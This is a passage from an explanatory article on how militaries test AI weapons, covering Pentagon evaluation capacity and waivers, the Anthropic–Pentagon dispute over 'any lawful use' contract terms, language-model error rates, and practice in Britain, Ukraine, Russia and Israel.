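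Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but say the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate AI at the same pace. In May 2026, for example, it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They also note that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations under the strategy. They expect soldiers to distrust and bypass systems whose failure modes nobody has identified. If so, skipping tests would not speed up adoption.

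The legal article *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises the waivers themselves, arguing that the board turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The effect of a waiver depends largely on what the board waives. Skipping a duplicate form does no harm, but if a network goes untested, nobody can replace the missing evidence by reading its design.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

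In early 2026 the reliability of AI in weapons became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The January strategy requires suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented coercion of a major US technology company. In October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label.

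Anthropic's main argument about weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in February, was that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon answered that it did not want AI weapons without human involvement, but that a company should not restrict the military's lawful use of a product.

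The Pentagon can hold that position without believing that the models are reliable. It claims that the military should judge whether they are, which is a reasonable division of labour if the military has enough testers to do it well. Neither the supplier nor the armed force can judge a weapon's reliability alone, because the supplier knows more about its model's training and failures and the armed force knows more about the mission.

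Kane and Chaudhry report that, on one benchmark, advanced language models gave invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from the spring of 2025, so the rates probably do not describe current models, and answering factual questions is very different from choosing a target. Language models also differ from the small recognition networks in most deep-learning weapons. A drone that follows a truck has one narrow task that testers can define, whereas a language model can do thousands of tasks, so good results on one are weak evidence about another. Suppliers also replace language models often.

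### Practice in other countries

There is less evidence from elsewhere. Britain's rules for military AI, in Joint Service Publication 936, describe what British forces ought to do, but only an audit or test results could show whether they do it.

Ukraine's practice is easier to observe, because its soldiers and manufacturers talk to researchers and journalists. Ukraine retrains networks on new combat footage, which is the closest existing example of using combat as a test. But the published success rates for strikes don't show what tests a new version must pass before it reaches the front.

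For Russia, the claims about the Tyuvik drone come from its developers and are not independent evidence, and the filling-station strike was a single failure of an experimental weapon. Legal scholars know enough about Israel's Harpy and SPICE-250 to explain how they select targets, but that knowledge does not establish how often the weapons select the wrong one.

Whether a state has endorsed the 2023 declaration on military AI is weak evidence of how thoroughly it tests its weapons. Russia and China have not endorsed it, but either might test thoroughly and keep the results secret, and a state that has endorsed it might still skip tests when in a hurry.
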